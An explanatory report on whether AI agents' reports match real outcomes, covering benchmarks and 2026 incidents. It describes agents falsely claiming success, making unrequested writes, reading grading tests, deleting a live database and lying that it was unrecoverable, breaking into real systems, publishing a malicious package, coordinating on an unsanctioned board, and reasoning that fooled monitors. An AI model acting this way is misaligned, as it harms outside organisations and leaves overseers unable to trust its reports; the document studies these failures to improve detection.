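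Using the hints better would not solve the problem. Trofimov and Novikov compared the hints with what an agent would need to rule out each anomaly and found partial support for only one, the duplicated effect. Even there, the hint can indicate that repetition is safe but cannot supply an identifier. If a payment tool is safe to repeat only with an identifier, its input template can include a field for one, but none of the hints cover how to use it. The hints also cannot express a status query, a hold or the terms of a refund.

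The census covers what tools declare, and a tool may have better protections than its hints suggest. For instance, a payment tool might reject duplicates without declaring that it does. Some of the 98,291 tools may therefore be safe to retry, but an agent that relies on the hints can't tell which ones.

An optional extension called Tasks partly fills the gap by letting a server answer a call with a handle, which the client can use to check progress later. This kind of status query suits slow operations such as refunds. Trofimov and Novikov examined an earlier version and pointed out that the handle can get lost on the way to the client, leaving the outcome unknown. The July revision redesigned the extension, but the server still has to deliver the handle. The hints may also change. The charter of Model Context Protocol's interest group on annotations mentions six separate proposals, and the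 group is considering annotations on a tool's results as well as its description.

### When is a better reply enough?

Making tools return more than "accepted" often solves this problem. Suppose the payment company's reply to the second request listed all payments for that invoice. The list would have two entries if the first payment had gone through and one if it hadn't, so the two histories would produce different transcripts. The agent would learn of a duplicate too late to prevent it, but in time to request a refund.

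A more detailed reply helps an agent distinguish two histories only if the tool's owner can tell them apart when it replies, and only if the reply arrives. A database can usually return the row it has just stored, which may be all anyone needs to know about a simple edit. But a payment company can't report today that a bank will return a refund next week. And if the company answers a second payment request while the first is still on its way, its list of payments will show only one.

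A detailed result can also be wrong. The Model Context Protocol lets a provider define a template for a tool's results, which the server must follow. A template could require a field for settlement status, which would be an improvement over free text. But checking a result against its template only tests its form, so "settled" passes whether or not the money has arrived.

Even a tool whose replies always arrive and are always accurate can miss how outsiders react to an agent's actions. Suppose an agent uses a mail tool to send a supplier an offer and withdraws it an hour later, and the tool confirms that the supplier received both messages. During that hour, the supplier may have done nothing, or he may have turned away another customer to free up capacity. The mail system's records are the same in either case, because he made his decision outside it and has no duty to report it. He might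 complain later, but the tool couldn't have included that in its reply.

Trofimov and Novikov see only one general safeguard, which is to control who can observe an effect before it is final. The agent could have held the offer until its user was sure. But a negotiating agent can't do that for long, because it has to send an offer to find out how the other side will react.

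## How often do agents' reports and the real end state disagree in tests?

In tests where researchers can inspect the final database, agents that fail a task usually finish as if they had completed it. This happened in roughly 70% to 85% of failures in several 2026 experiments, though the experiments counted slightly different things and the rates for individual models varied far more. All of the experiments used test environments that the researchers had built, often with deliberate faults or traps.

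### How end-state grading works

These tests use end-state grading, which compares the records an agent leaves behind with the records that the task should have produced. For the 120-euro refund, it might work like this:

1. The tester loads a small database of invented customers, orders and payments.
2. The agent talks to a simulated customer, usually a second AI model with a script, and calls tools that read and change the database.
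3. After the agent stops, a program compares the final database with a reference state, in which the right order has one refund of 120 euros and nothing else has changed.
4. The tester resets the database and runs the task again.

A missing refund, a second refund or a refund on another customer's order shows up as a difference from the reference state, whatever the agent told the customer. The agent can reach the reference state by any sequence of actions.

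τ-bench, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues released in 2024, applied this method to customer-service conversations in which the agent also had to follow company policy. Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, describe how its retail tasks work. The grader replays the correct actions on a clean copy of the database and compares the result with the agent's. Some tasks also check what the agent told the customer.

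Later benchmarks have extended τ-bench more than replaced it, and Hsu and Lu were still using 18 of its tasks in August 2026. In τ²-bench (2025), both the agent and the user can act on the shared system. AppWorld (2024) tests coding agents in simulated personal apps. It accepts different solutions and checks for unexpected changes.

### Failed runs that end normally

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) introduces a sandbox called Thinkingbox and 507 business cases to run in it. The cases cover online retail, hotel bookings, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. The simulated user reveals some facts only if the agent asks. An agent fails a case if it creates a duplicate ticket or changes an unrelated customer's record.

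Eighteen models each attempted every case 20 times. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass rate, 66.5%, and passed 241 cases on all 20 attempts. GPT-5.4 had a similar pass rate, 65.4%, but passed only 128 cases on all 20 attempts. For GPT-5.4 in particular, a correct end state on one run is weak evidence that the next run of the same job will also end correctly.

To find out what a simpler check would have missed, the researchers examined 79,853 failed runs by 12 of the models. In 84.9% of them, the agent's last message marked the job as done and asked no question. In 67.2%, the agent had also changed something with a tool and the last tool reply contained no explicit error. The database comparison found a wrong value in 77.6% of the failed runs, a missing change in 25.4% and an extra change in 43.3%.

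A clean ending isn't always a false claim, since an agent that admits it can't help and closes the conversation would count too. The figures measure how much the end of a conversation reveals about the result, and the answer is not much. The 12 models made 121,680 attempts, of which 41,827 succeeded. Even if every successful run ended cleanly, the share of clean endings that were failures was at least

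67,763 / (67,763 + 41,827) = 62%.

These models passed only 34% of their attempts on average, about half of Claude Opus 5's rate, so stronger models would give a lower figure.

Many of the transcripts contained a warning. On average across 14 models, Li and colleagues put 79.9% of failures in a category for runs with a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent never recovered. Their rules check for this category first, so placing a failure there doesn't establish its cause. But the high share suggests that much of the evidence was in the transcripts and went unread.

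### Measuring false claims directly

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) defines false success as an agent's claim of completion that the state of the environment contradicts. On AppWorld, false success accounted for 75.8% of failures among agent designs that explicitly signal completion. The rate for individual models ranged from 13% to 89%. Agents often read the apps' data, changed nothing and reported that they had finished. They did this more often on easier tasks.

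AI judges that read the transcripts tended to accept agents' confident closing messages as evidence of success, so having a second model read every transcript would be a less dependable safeguard than it sounds.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) instead checks an agent's claims against the agent's own tool records, so the evidence is already in the transcript. A report can pass this check and still be false if the records were misleading or went out of date. According to the paper, Anthropic, OpenAI and METR (a research organisation that tests AI models) now report on overclaiming.

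*Incident-Arena* (2026), which tests agents on repairing faulty software systems, includes an example of the second problem. In a special version of one task, an outside process restored a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. The agent reported the fault as resolved in 11 of 17 runs. Each time, it had made a test change that succeeded just before the fault returned, so its check was accurate but its report was false about a second later. On the normal version, the agent repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs.

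Agents sometimes report success even when they have already received evidence of failure. In the robot-control tasks of *RUIBench* (2026), 82.1% of Claude Code's failed runs and 70.9% of Codex's ended with a claim of completion. A fresh AI judge, given only the final camera frames that the agent had already received, recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. The main test covered only 30 tasks, so these percentages are rough.

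Coding agents can do most of a job correctly and still misreport the last step. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed its work and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong place, so the work never reached the pull request (the proposed change) it was meant to update. Overstated success makes up 69.3% of the unfaithful claims that the paper classifies, but this figure doesn't measure how often agents' reports are unfaithful.

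An agent can also reach the right end state but fail to report it properly. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) tests agents that move around and handle objects. One model reached the goal in 399 runs but never reported it in 201 of them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro made this mistake only four times. Hsu and Lu checked both the agent's messages and the database in 252 trials. In ten of them, the database was right but the message failed the check.

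Thinkingbox would miss most errors in which an agent makes the right change but describes it wrongly, because its grader doesn't check the final message in 477 of its 507 cases.

### Browser agents and false "Saved" messages

A browser agent relies on what web pages display, as a person does. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Yin, Guan and colleagues ran 519 tasks on seven self-hosted websites. They ran each task once on the normal site and once with an added problem, such as a slow network, a decoy record, or a "Saved" message for a change that never reached the server. They designed every problem so that a competent user could notice and work around it.

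The grader checks a list of required changes and a list of data that the agent must leave alone. In one task, the agent has to mark five unread invoice emails as read. It fails if it marks only four, or if it marks all five plus an unrelated message.

The added problems lowered the pass rates of the six main agents by 22.9 percentage points on average. Of the runs on altered sites that an agent declared finished, 54% to 85% had failed, depending on the agent. In 75% of the failures that the researchers classified for these agents, the agent had declared the run finished when a required change was missing.

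This too is slightly broader than a false claim, because declaring a run finished is the action that ends it. A narrower category includes only failures where the agent's final reasoning contains a word such as "saved" or "success". It covers 1,454 of 3,037 classified failures, or 48%, though that count includes three more agents that saw only screenshots and often got stuck before finishing.

Agents failed 70% of the runs with forged success responses. In a typical case, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return on a shopping site, received the forged response and stopped at its fifth step. It never opened the order's status, where it could have seen that nothing had changed.

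People also had trouble with the altered sites, but less. On a subset of 140 tasks, their first-attempt pass rate fell from 76.4% to 66.4%. Yin and colleagues don't report how often the people who failed believed they had succeeded, so the comparison covers only task success.

### Why the rates don't carry over to deployment

The headline figures answer two different questions.

| Test | Result | Share of what |
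|---|---:|---|
| Thinkingbox | 84.9% ended cleanly | Failed runs |
| *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, on AppWorld | 75.8% claimed completion | Failed runs of agents that signal completion |
| *RUIBench* | 70.9% and 82.1% claimed completion | Failed runs |
| Yin and colleagues | 54% to 85% had failed | Altered-site runs that the agent declared finished |

An operator who reads "your refund is done" needs a figure of the kind in the last row: how often is a job that the agent reports as done actually wrong? Let *p* be the share of jobs that fail, *q* the share of failures that the agent reports as done, and *s* the share of successes that it reports as done. Then

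P(failed | reported done) = *pq* / (*pq* + (1 − *p*)*s*).

Suppose an agent reports 80% of its failures and all of its successes as done. If half of all jobs fail, 44% of its "done" reports are false. If only 5% fail, 4% are false, even though the agent is just as bad at noticing its failures.

These tests cannot establish the value of *p* for a real business. Yin and colleagues put a problem into every altered run, whereas a real website may work properly for months. Thinkingbox is in some respects easier than real use, because its users cooperate and the researchers removed requests with no clear answer. An agent in real use could therefore do better or worse than in either test.

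To estimate how often reports and end states disagree in deployment, someone would have to inspect the end states of real jobs and decide what each should have been. Testers control the database and wrote the correct answer, so they are measuring disagreements where they are already easy to detect.

### Changes that nobody asked for

An agent that has done everything the user wanted may also have changed something else. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested eleven models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the writes (changes to stored data or messages sent) that the request authorised. Any other write the agent made counted as unauthorised, except for minor bookkeeping such as marking an email as read after replying to it.

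In one task, a user asks the agent to answer a client's urgent complaint about a software timeout. The office has an open internal ticket about the complaint. Four of the eleven models sent the reply and then commented on the ticket, which nobody had asked them to do.

A check for the reply alone would pass the run. Comparing the whole database with a reference state, as Thinkingbox does, would reveal the comment if the reference state didn't include it.

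Agents made unauthorised writes in 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. However, 192 of the 252 runs behind the 12.8% came from 45 tasks where the request is ambiguous, for instance because two emails have the same subject, and the agent is supposed to ask before it writes anything. The benchmark sets no goal for these tasks, so it counts every run on them as achieving the goal. On the other tasks, agents made an unauthorised write in 60 of 1,477 successful runs (4.1%), which is the better estimate of how often they finished a clear task and did something extra.

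Success rates were a poor predictor of unauthorised writes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 achieved the goal about equally often (88.1% and 87.6%), but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised writes in 7.5% of its runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. Telling three of the models to ask before riskier writes cut their rates of unauthorised writes by 52% to 71%. It also lowered their goal rates by 13 to 17 percentage points, and a benchmark that scored only goals would have shown only this drop.

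Whether an extra write counts as harm is debatable, since many offices would welcome the ticket comment. The researchers describe their boundary as a default that others can audit, and say it measures unauthorised action, not damage. When they counted only writes visible to people outside the office, the overall rate fell from 15.2% to 7.6%, and the ticket comment no longer counted. When they instead excused any extra change to an object the agent was already allowed to change, the rate was 13.3%. The ranking of the models stayed broadly similar under both rules.

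Three outsiders also judged 106 writes without seeing the benchmark's verdicts. They reached a clear majority on 78 and agreed with the benchmark on 72 of those. In the other six, they approved a write that the benchmark had flagged, so the benchmark was a little stricter than they were. Nobody could judge the consequences of the writes, because the effect of a ticket comment, for example, depends on the colleagues who read it, and the benchmark doesn't include any.

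### When the reference state is wrong

End-state grading is reliable only if the reference state and the task instructions are correct. After their first batch of trials, Hsu and Lu found that 8 of their 18 adapted tasks differed from the originals, always in the customer's part. The errors came from their adaptation, not from τ-bench. They fixed the tasks and reran 384 trials. Translation can introduce similar errors. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts this kind of test to Southeast Asian languages, lists 2,894 approved corrections. It applies a correction to future test runs only if the error could affect the agent's behaviour or the grading.

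Reference answers can be very unreliable in a related field, text-to-SQL, where tests ask a model to turn a question into a database query. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that 48% of the examples sampled had to be corrected. Six examples also needed changes to the database, because it contained too little data to distinguish a wrong query from a right one.

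The same weakness could affect tests of agents. If each customer in a test database has only one order, an agent that always refunds the customer's first order will pass, although it would sometimes refund the wrong order in a real shop. The retail database in Thinkingbox has only 86 rows across 22 tables, so its tests may miss some faults like this.

Thinkingbox also allows only one correct end state per case and excludes jobs with several defensible outcomes. This makes the grading fairer but removes the cases that people would argue about. The simulated customers are another source of error, because an agent may fail for believing a detail that a customer invented. AI judges flagged 6.3% of the customers' follow-up messages as containing unsupported facts, but human reviewers confirmed only about half of the flagged messages they sampled.

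### Correct results that conceal other activity

A correct end state reveals little about how the agent reached it. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) ran Codex with three models on 77 tasks, three times each, inside an isolated virtual machine. Their software recorded the programs the agent started, the files it opened and the internet hosts it contacted, including activity by any script it ran.

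For 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed every test. Two of the researchers read the reports on these and found activity unrelated to the task in 16 combinations (18.2%). In eight of these, the agent contacted services that the task didn't call for; in five, it explored its surroundings; and in six, it read the files containing the grading tests, with some combinations counted more than once. In 15 combinations, the agent reached the result without some or all of the guidance supplied with the task, and in two of these it ran the benchmark's own solution script.

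A combination counts if any one of its three runs shows the behaviour, so the share of runs with unrelated activity is between 6% and 18%. Whether all of the flagged activity was unrelated is also debatable. One of the flagged agents had to find fabricated citations, and it tried a general web search when a citation database gave no clear match. Many people would call that diligent. Reading the grading tests is harder to defend, because passing them then proves much less. All six cases involved the same model, deepseek-v4-flash.

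The test results look the same in all of these cases, so an evaluator still needs a record of the run, and a transcript provides only part of it. Bühler and colleagues point out that a transcript's smallest unit is a single action, so when an agent runs a script, the transcript shows one command and none of the files or hosts the script used. In one citation run, a single action in the transcript made 35 connections to the citation database to look up seven titles.

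AgentSpy records those connections, but only from the agent's side. If a script uploads a file, the log shows the file being opened and the host the machine contacted. It doesn't show what the host's owner then does with the file, because that happens on a computer the tester doesn't control.

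## In real incidents, who found out what the agent had done, and when?

In a test, the researcher owns the database and can check it directly. When an agent gets into someone else's system, either the owner notices or the developer has to work it out from its own records. Developers found four of the seven cases below by reviewing old runs, usually months later. In two others, the owner or a user of the affected system reported the problem within days. The table gives a range where only the month of an event is public.

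| Incident | What was recorded | What happened outside | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | The agent's session with its user | The agent deleted a live database | The user | Soon afterwards, while he was still working on the project |
| Anthropic's fourth incident, January 2026 | One test run | Claude broke into outside systems | Anthropic, in August | 6 to 8 months |
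| Anthropic's first three incidents, from April 2026 | Six test runs | Claude got into the systems of three organisations, and a package it published ran on 15 systems | Anthropic, on 24 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Medicare statistics portal, June 2026 | Internal training and testing activity | The agent retrieved non-public files and wrote files of its own | OpenAI, by 12 August | Up to 8 weeks, then 4 more before OpenAI told the agency |
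| New South Wales bushfire data, June 2026 | Internal agent activity | Agents retrieved non-public historical data | OpenAI, on 29 September | 3 to 4 months |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | The runs of about 1,200 agents and their messages to each other | A three-day attack on the company's systems | Hugging Face | It disclosed the attack three days after it ended |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | A test run | Claude tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software project | The institute | It reported the case within five weeks |

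### One disclosure led to most of the others

From 11 to 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible. Hugging Face therefore knew about the attack at least four days before OpenAI linked it to its agents, even though OpenAI had the agents' transcripts.

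METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not sanctioned, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. A single transcript would have shown only a fraction of this activity.

OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to begin reviewing its own tests two days later. OpenAI also began reviewing its earlier training and testing, which is how it found the Australian websites in August. If Hugging Face had not noticed anything, these other incidents might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

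### Three months unread, one day to find

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The average of about one run in 23,500 means little, because one outside company, Irregular, built all the affected tests.

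Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to find information hidden on another machine. According to its prompts, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and neither company knew.

In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The July post mentions that the model extracted data. Anthropic's September assessment adds that the model deleted records. In another run, an internal research model got into one company's application and stopped once it concluded that the system was real.

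The sixth run had the widest reach. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. PyPI's security systems then removed the package automatically.

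An outsider's software had therefore caught a bad package from the run within about an hour, but it had not detected that an AI agent had escaped a test. Anthropic learned of the package only when it reviewed the transcripts.

Anthropic started that review on Thursday 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests the same day and had identified all three incidents by Friday. It sent notifications the following Monday. The two organisations it could reach had not detected the activity. The earliest incidents date from April, so the evidence of them had gone unread for about three months.

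Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, quotes Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, who found it concerning that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring. Anthropic thinks such monitoring would have exposed the problem sooner. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so there was plenty of time to step in.

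The quick review missed a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the search overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access, including the one with this incident. The company noticed the omission in August, while it was assembling transcripts to share with METR.

Anthropic then ran a much broader search, covering roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%). Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents again and no others "of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out milder ones.

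METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff. The report on Anthropic that METR published in November covers the pace of the company's research. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, notes that this report is separate from the incident investigation.

### How the news reached the Australian government

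The Medicare case has an unusually detailed timeline because the Australian government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament in November 2026. Medicare is Australia's national health insurance system, and the agency Services Australia runs its public statistics portal. OpenAI had asked an experimental model, which lacked the full safeguards of its public products, how much the government spends per resident on skin medicines in communities in the state of Victoria. The model struggled to find the figures and got into parts of the portal that were not public.

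The table combines the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) with the later public statements. Dates are in Australian Eastern time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---:|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
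| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the vulnerability exists | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator have been told | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | 97 |
| 28 September | OpenAI publishes a fuller account and apologises | 101 |

The commonly reported figure of 84 days, as in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, is slightly different because it counts from 18 June, the US date when the agent got in.

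At least 29 of the 83 days before the email passed after OpenAI had documented the breach. During that time, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The formal notice came a week after the meeting, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

The email then went unread for almost 36 hours. OpenAI had sent it to an address for security tip-offs from the public, which the agency checked once a day. The address also attracts hoaxes, and the staff had to confirm that the vulnerability was real before they could treat the email as a report of a breach.

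A system can refuse an agent's request without anyone learning of the attempt. Albanese said the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent before the agent found a way around, but in the published timeline, the agency's investigation begins only with the email.

OpenAI's account of what the agent took also changed. The email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. Two weeks later, a spokesperson told Information Age (*OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*) that the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Four days after that, OpenAI published a fuller account, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to IT-Online's report of it, the model had retrieved internal files and credentials as well as statistics. Presumably OpenAI learned more about the run over those weeks, but the agency began its work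 with the first account.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October and said the company had learnt "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). At the same hearing, Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government sites and would have reported any within days.

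In July, Anthropic sent its notifications three days after identifying the incidents, which supports Orr on that point. But he compares only the time from discovery to notice. An affected organisation is also exposed from the action to its discovery, and that period was longer for Anthropic's earliest incidents than for the Medicare breach.

### Reading 50 petabytes

In its August review, OpenAI found activity at three Australian sites besides Medicare. It kept searching, and on 29 September it found a sixth Australian government site, a New South Wales government website from which agents had taken non-public historical bushfire data in June. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that OpenAI notified the state government and the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency, after a 48-hour review.

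Notification took two days, down from four weeks or more. Discovering the access took longer than in the Medicare case, between 91 and 120 days depending on when in June it happened. The Guardian attributed the slower discovery to the volume of data.

That volume is 50 petabytes, or 50 million gigabytes. The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe* quotes a post by OpenAI saying that it is working back through the records month by month. Kwon told the inquiry that the review will go back to November 2025. It costs more than US$500,000 a day. The same article gives an estimate of 66 million years to read the records by hand, so OpenAI uses AI to search for signs such as altered websites and access to credentials.

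By early October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. A notice doesn't necessarily mean an agent compromised a system or took private data, according to TechCentral.ie's *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*. OpenAI says it prefers to notify organisations when its models' activity exposes a possible weakness, even if the information may have been meant for the public.

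The Australian sites and Anthropic's four incidents are mainly cases where the developer had enough evidence in its transcripts to detect the access but hadn't read them. This is the easiest of the failures to fix, but OpenAI's bill gives some idea of what it costs to read the transcripts afterwards.

### Transcripts that misdescribed the world

A careless reading of Anthropic's transcripts could have led to the wrong conclusion. The prompts incorrectly stated that there was no internet access, and Mythos 5's written reasoning then repeatedly included the claim that everything it encountered was simulated.

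The tool results in the same transcript suggested that the system was real, but the accompanying commentary explained this evidence away. When Anthropic showed the results one at a time to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to read them as signs of a real system.

That commentary can mislead automated monitors too. When Anthropic tested several monitors on the incidents, its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. A different type, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that no real harm was taking place. AI judges in the AppWorld tests failed in much the same way when they accepted agents' confident closing messages. A monitor that looked at the tool results separately from the agent's explanations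 might do better, though Anthropic doesn't report testing one.

In July the company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, reasoning that Claude had believed it was in a simulation. In September it withdrew that explanation and attributed the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements.

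Anthropic had also been encouraged that its research model stopped on its own. When Anthropic later restarted that run from various points, the model continued the attack in most of the reruns. The July transcript had accurately recorded what the model did, but that outcome was not typical.

In the UK AI Security Institute's case, the internet connection was deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the institute reported the incident on 4 August. Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When it failed, it turned to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, but the attack did not succeed.

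Kumari summarises the findings that the institute and Anthropic published on 23 October in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The model had again treated real targets as simulated in its reasoning, but it often continued after the institute told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. When Anthropic replayed the run from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. At least for this model, treating the targets as simulated therefore looks more like an excuse than a mistake.

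The Replit case is older and happened in ordinary use. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He wrote on X that the agent had deleted his live database although he had told it to make no changes. It then told him that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried the restore function anyway, and it worked. The session recorded the deletion accurately, but the agent's claim that it could not be undone was false, and Lemkin could only check that claim on the database itself.

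### Effects that no transcript contained

None of the seven cases belongs wholly in this category, but several of them have a part that does.

At the Victorian Department of Health, OpenAI's agents used an exposed access key to retrieve survey statistics and details of how a reporting system was set up. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this should have been accessible, because that depends on the access policies of the agency that runs the system. Someone could therefore learn from the transcript exactly what the agents retrieved, but not whether they were allowed to have it.

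Marles had at first described the activity at the three other Australian sites as "entirely normal", with only public information involved. Four days later, OpenAI released a statement that listed application settings and operational logs from a New South Wales crime statistics tool, as well as the Victorian material. At the third site, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, OpenAI reported failed attempts to bypass access controls and downloads of material that appears to have been public. Marles and OpenAI may both have given their accounts in good faith, and resolving the difference requires someone who knows what each site meant to publish.

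Anthropic describes what followed at one of the 15 systems that ran the Mythos 5 package, so the owners of the other 14 would have to check whether it had any lasting effect on theirs. A transcript also wouldn't show the cleanup, which Anthropic was still doing with two of the organisations when it published, or the time the GitHub maintainer spent dealing with fictitious people.

In the Medicare incident, OpenAI concluded from its own review that no patient records were accessed. With help from the Signals Directorate, the Australian government opened a separate forensic investigation that can examine the affected server. Only the government's investigation could find anything the agent's actions triggered on that server after the run ended.

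### Which incidents are missing from the list?

The table above can include only incidents that were discovered, and the method of discovery determines which kinds appear. Anthropic and OpenAI searched their own records, so they could find only incidents that had left a trace there. As expected from such a search, none of the cases consists entirely of effects outside the transcript. The search therefore can't establish whether such cases are rare or common.

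Six of the seven incidents also come from testing or training, where the developer has the complete runs and can read them freely. Customers' traffic reaches the developer as separate requests, some of which it doesn't keep, so the developer could have much less to search after a similar incident at an operator.

Such incidents may be much rarer in customers' use. In its tests, Anthropic told Claude to attack something and left out the cyber safeguards of its released products. The company says those safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it first reported, and it considers the behaviour unlikely where nobody has asked for a cyberattack. The Medicare case is some evidence against that view, because the agent's task was an ordinary research question. But the case involved another company's experimental model, also with reduced safeguards, so it is little evidence of how often a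 released product would do the same.

The Replit incident, the one case from customers' use, was very easy to discover because it affected the agent's own user, who was looking at the application and whose data had disappeared. An outsider would have far less reason to look if an agent had copied their records without changing anything.

Official statistics won't fill the gap at present. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation into the Medicare breach because nobody had formally reported a crime. (The government has since accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review into the incident, which include compulsory reporting within a fixed time.)

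The cases also don't show how often affected organisations notice. The two that Anthropic reached had both missed the activity, but even if three in four organisations normally noticed, two chosen at random would both miss it one time in sixteen.

Statisticians can estimate how much two incomplete lists have both missed, using a method called capture–recapture. As an invented example, suppose developers' reviews find 20 incidents, affected organisations report 10, and 4 incidents are on both lists. The organisations reported 4 of the 20 that the reviews found, or 20%. If they report 20% of all incidents, their 10 reports imply a total of

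20 × 10 / 4 = 50.

The two lists together contain 26 incidents, so about 24 would remain undiscovered.

Nobody can do this calculation for AI agents yet. The lists would have to be public, detailed enough to match incidents between them, and compiled independently. In 2026 they were closely connected, since Hugging Face's disclosure prompted the developers' reviews. The estimate would also be too low if some incidents leave no trace in the transcript and nothing that the affected organisation would recognise, because neither list could include them.

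## What can be measured at the system where the action lands?

An operator can learn what its agent did without waiting for an incident by collecting outcome telemetry. This is data on external effects, gathered at or near the affected system and linked to the action that caused them. For the 120-euro refund, it could be the result of a query to the payment company a few seconds after the request, a log of the connections the shop's server made, or a complaint three weeks later.

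### Read-back checks

The simplest method is the read-back check, a read-only query to see whether the action had its intended effect. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* builds these checks into a wrapper, a layer of software between the agent and its tools. For each action, a programmer writes a condition that the affected record must meet. When the agent records an invoice, for example, the row must exist and have the right invoice number and amount.

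Checking only that the row exists isn't enough, because a service can create the row and then fail before filling in the amount. Someone who knows the business has to write the full condition, because software can't infer it from the tool call.

The verifier is the part of the wrapper that tests the condition. It returns "true" if the condition holds, "false" if it doesn't, and "unknown" if the evidence is inconclusive. It needs the third answer because many databases keep several copies of their data and don't update them all at once. Suppose the payment company has stored the refund in one copy, and the verifier reads another that is two seconds behind. A verifier with only two answers would return "false", and the shop would order a second refund. A verifier that can return "unknown" lets the wrapper wait and check again.

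The whole procedure runs as follows.

1. The wrapper sends the request with an operation identifier.
2. If the reply is a clear success or a clear failure, the wrapper accepts it and stops.
3. If the reply is ambiguous, for instance a timeout, the wrapper waits and runs the verifier.
4. On "true" it reports success, on "false" it sends the request again with the same identifier, and on "unknown" it goes back to waiting.
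5. If it runs out of attempts, it reports failure.

This design prevents careless retries, but an operator who wants to know outcomes would need to make two changes. The first is to run the verifier after clear successes too, because step 2 never checks them and the wrapper would accept the forged "Saved" messages that fooled Yin and colleagues' browser agents. The second is to keep "unknown" as the recorded answer when the outcome is unresolved, because step 5 changes it to "failure" although the action may have gone through. Even then, the verifier can't distinguish "absent" from "not visible yet" unless the service documents its maximum delay.

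The paper tests the wrapper on simulated tools, with a small Gemini model as the agent. One job is to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message, and the other is to record an invoice. The simulator adds timeouts, late updates, partial writes and conflicts at three levels, with the chance of a timeout rising from 5% to 35%. Each figure in the table comes from 25 runs.

| Job and fault level | Runs with duplicates: no wrapper | Runs with duplicates: wrapper | Success: no wrapper | Success: wrapper |
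|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Customer, low | 20% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| Customer, medium | 44% | 16% | 84% | 100% |
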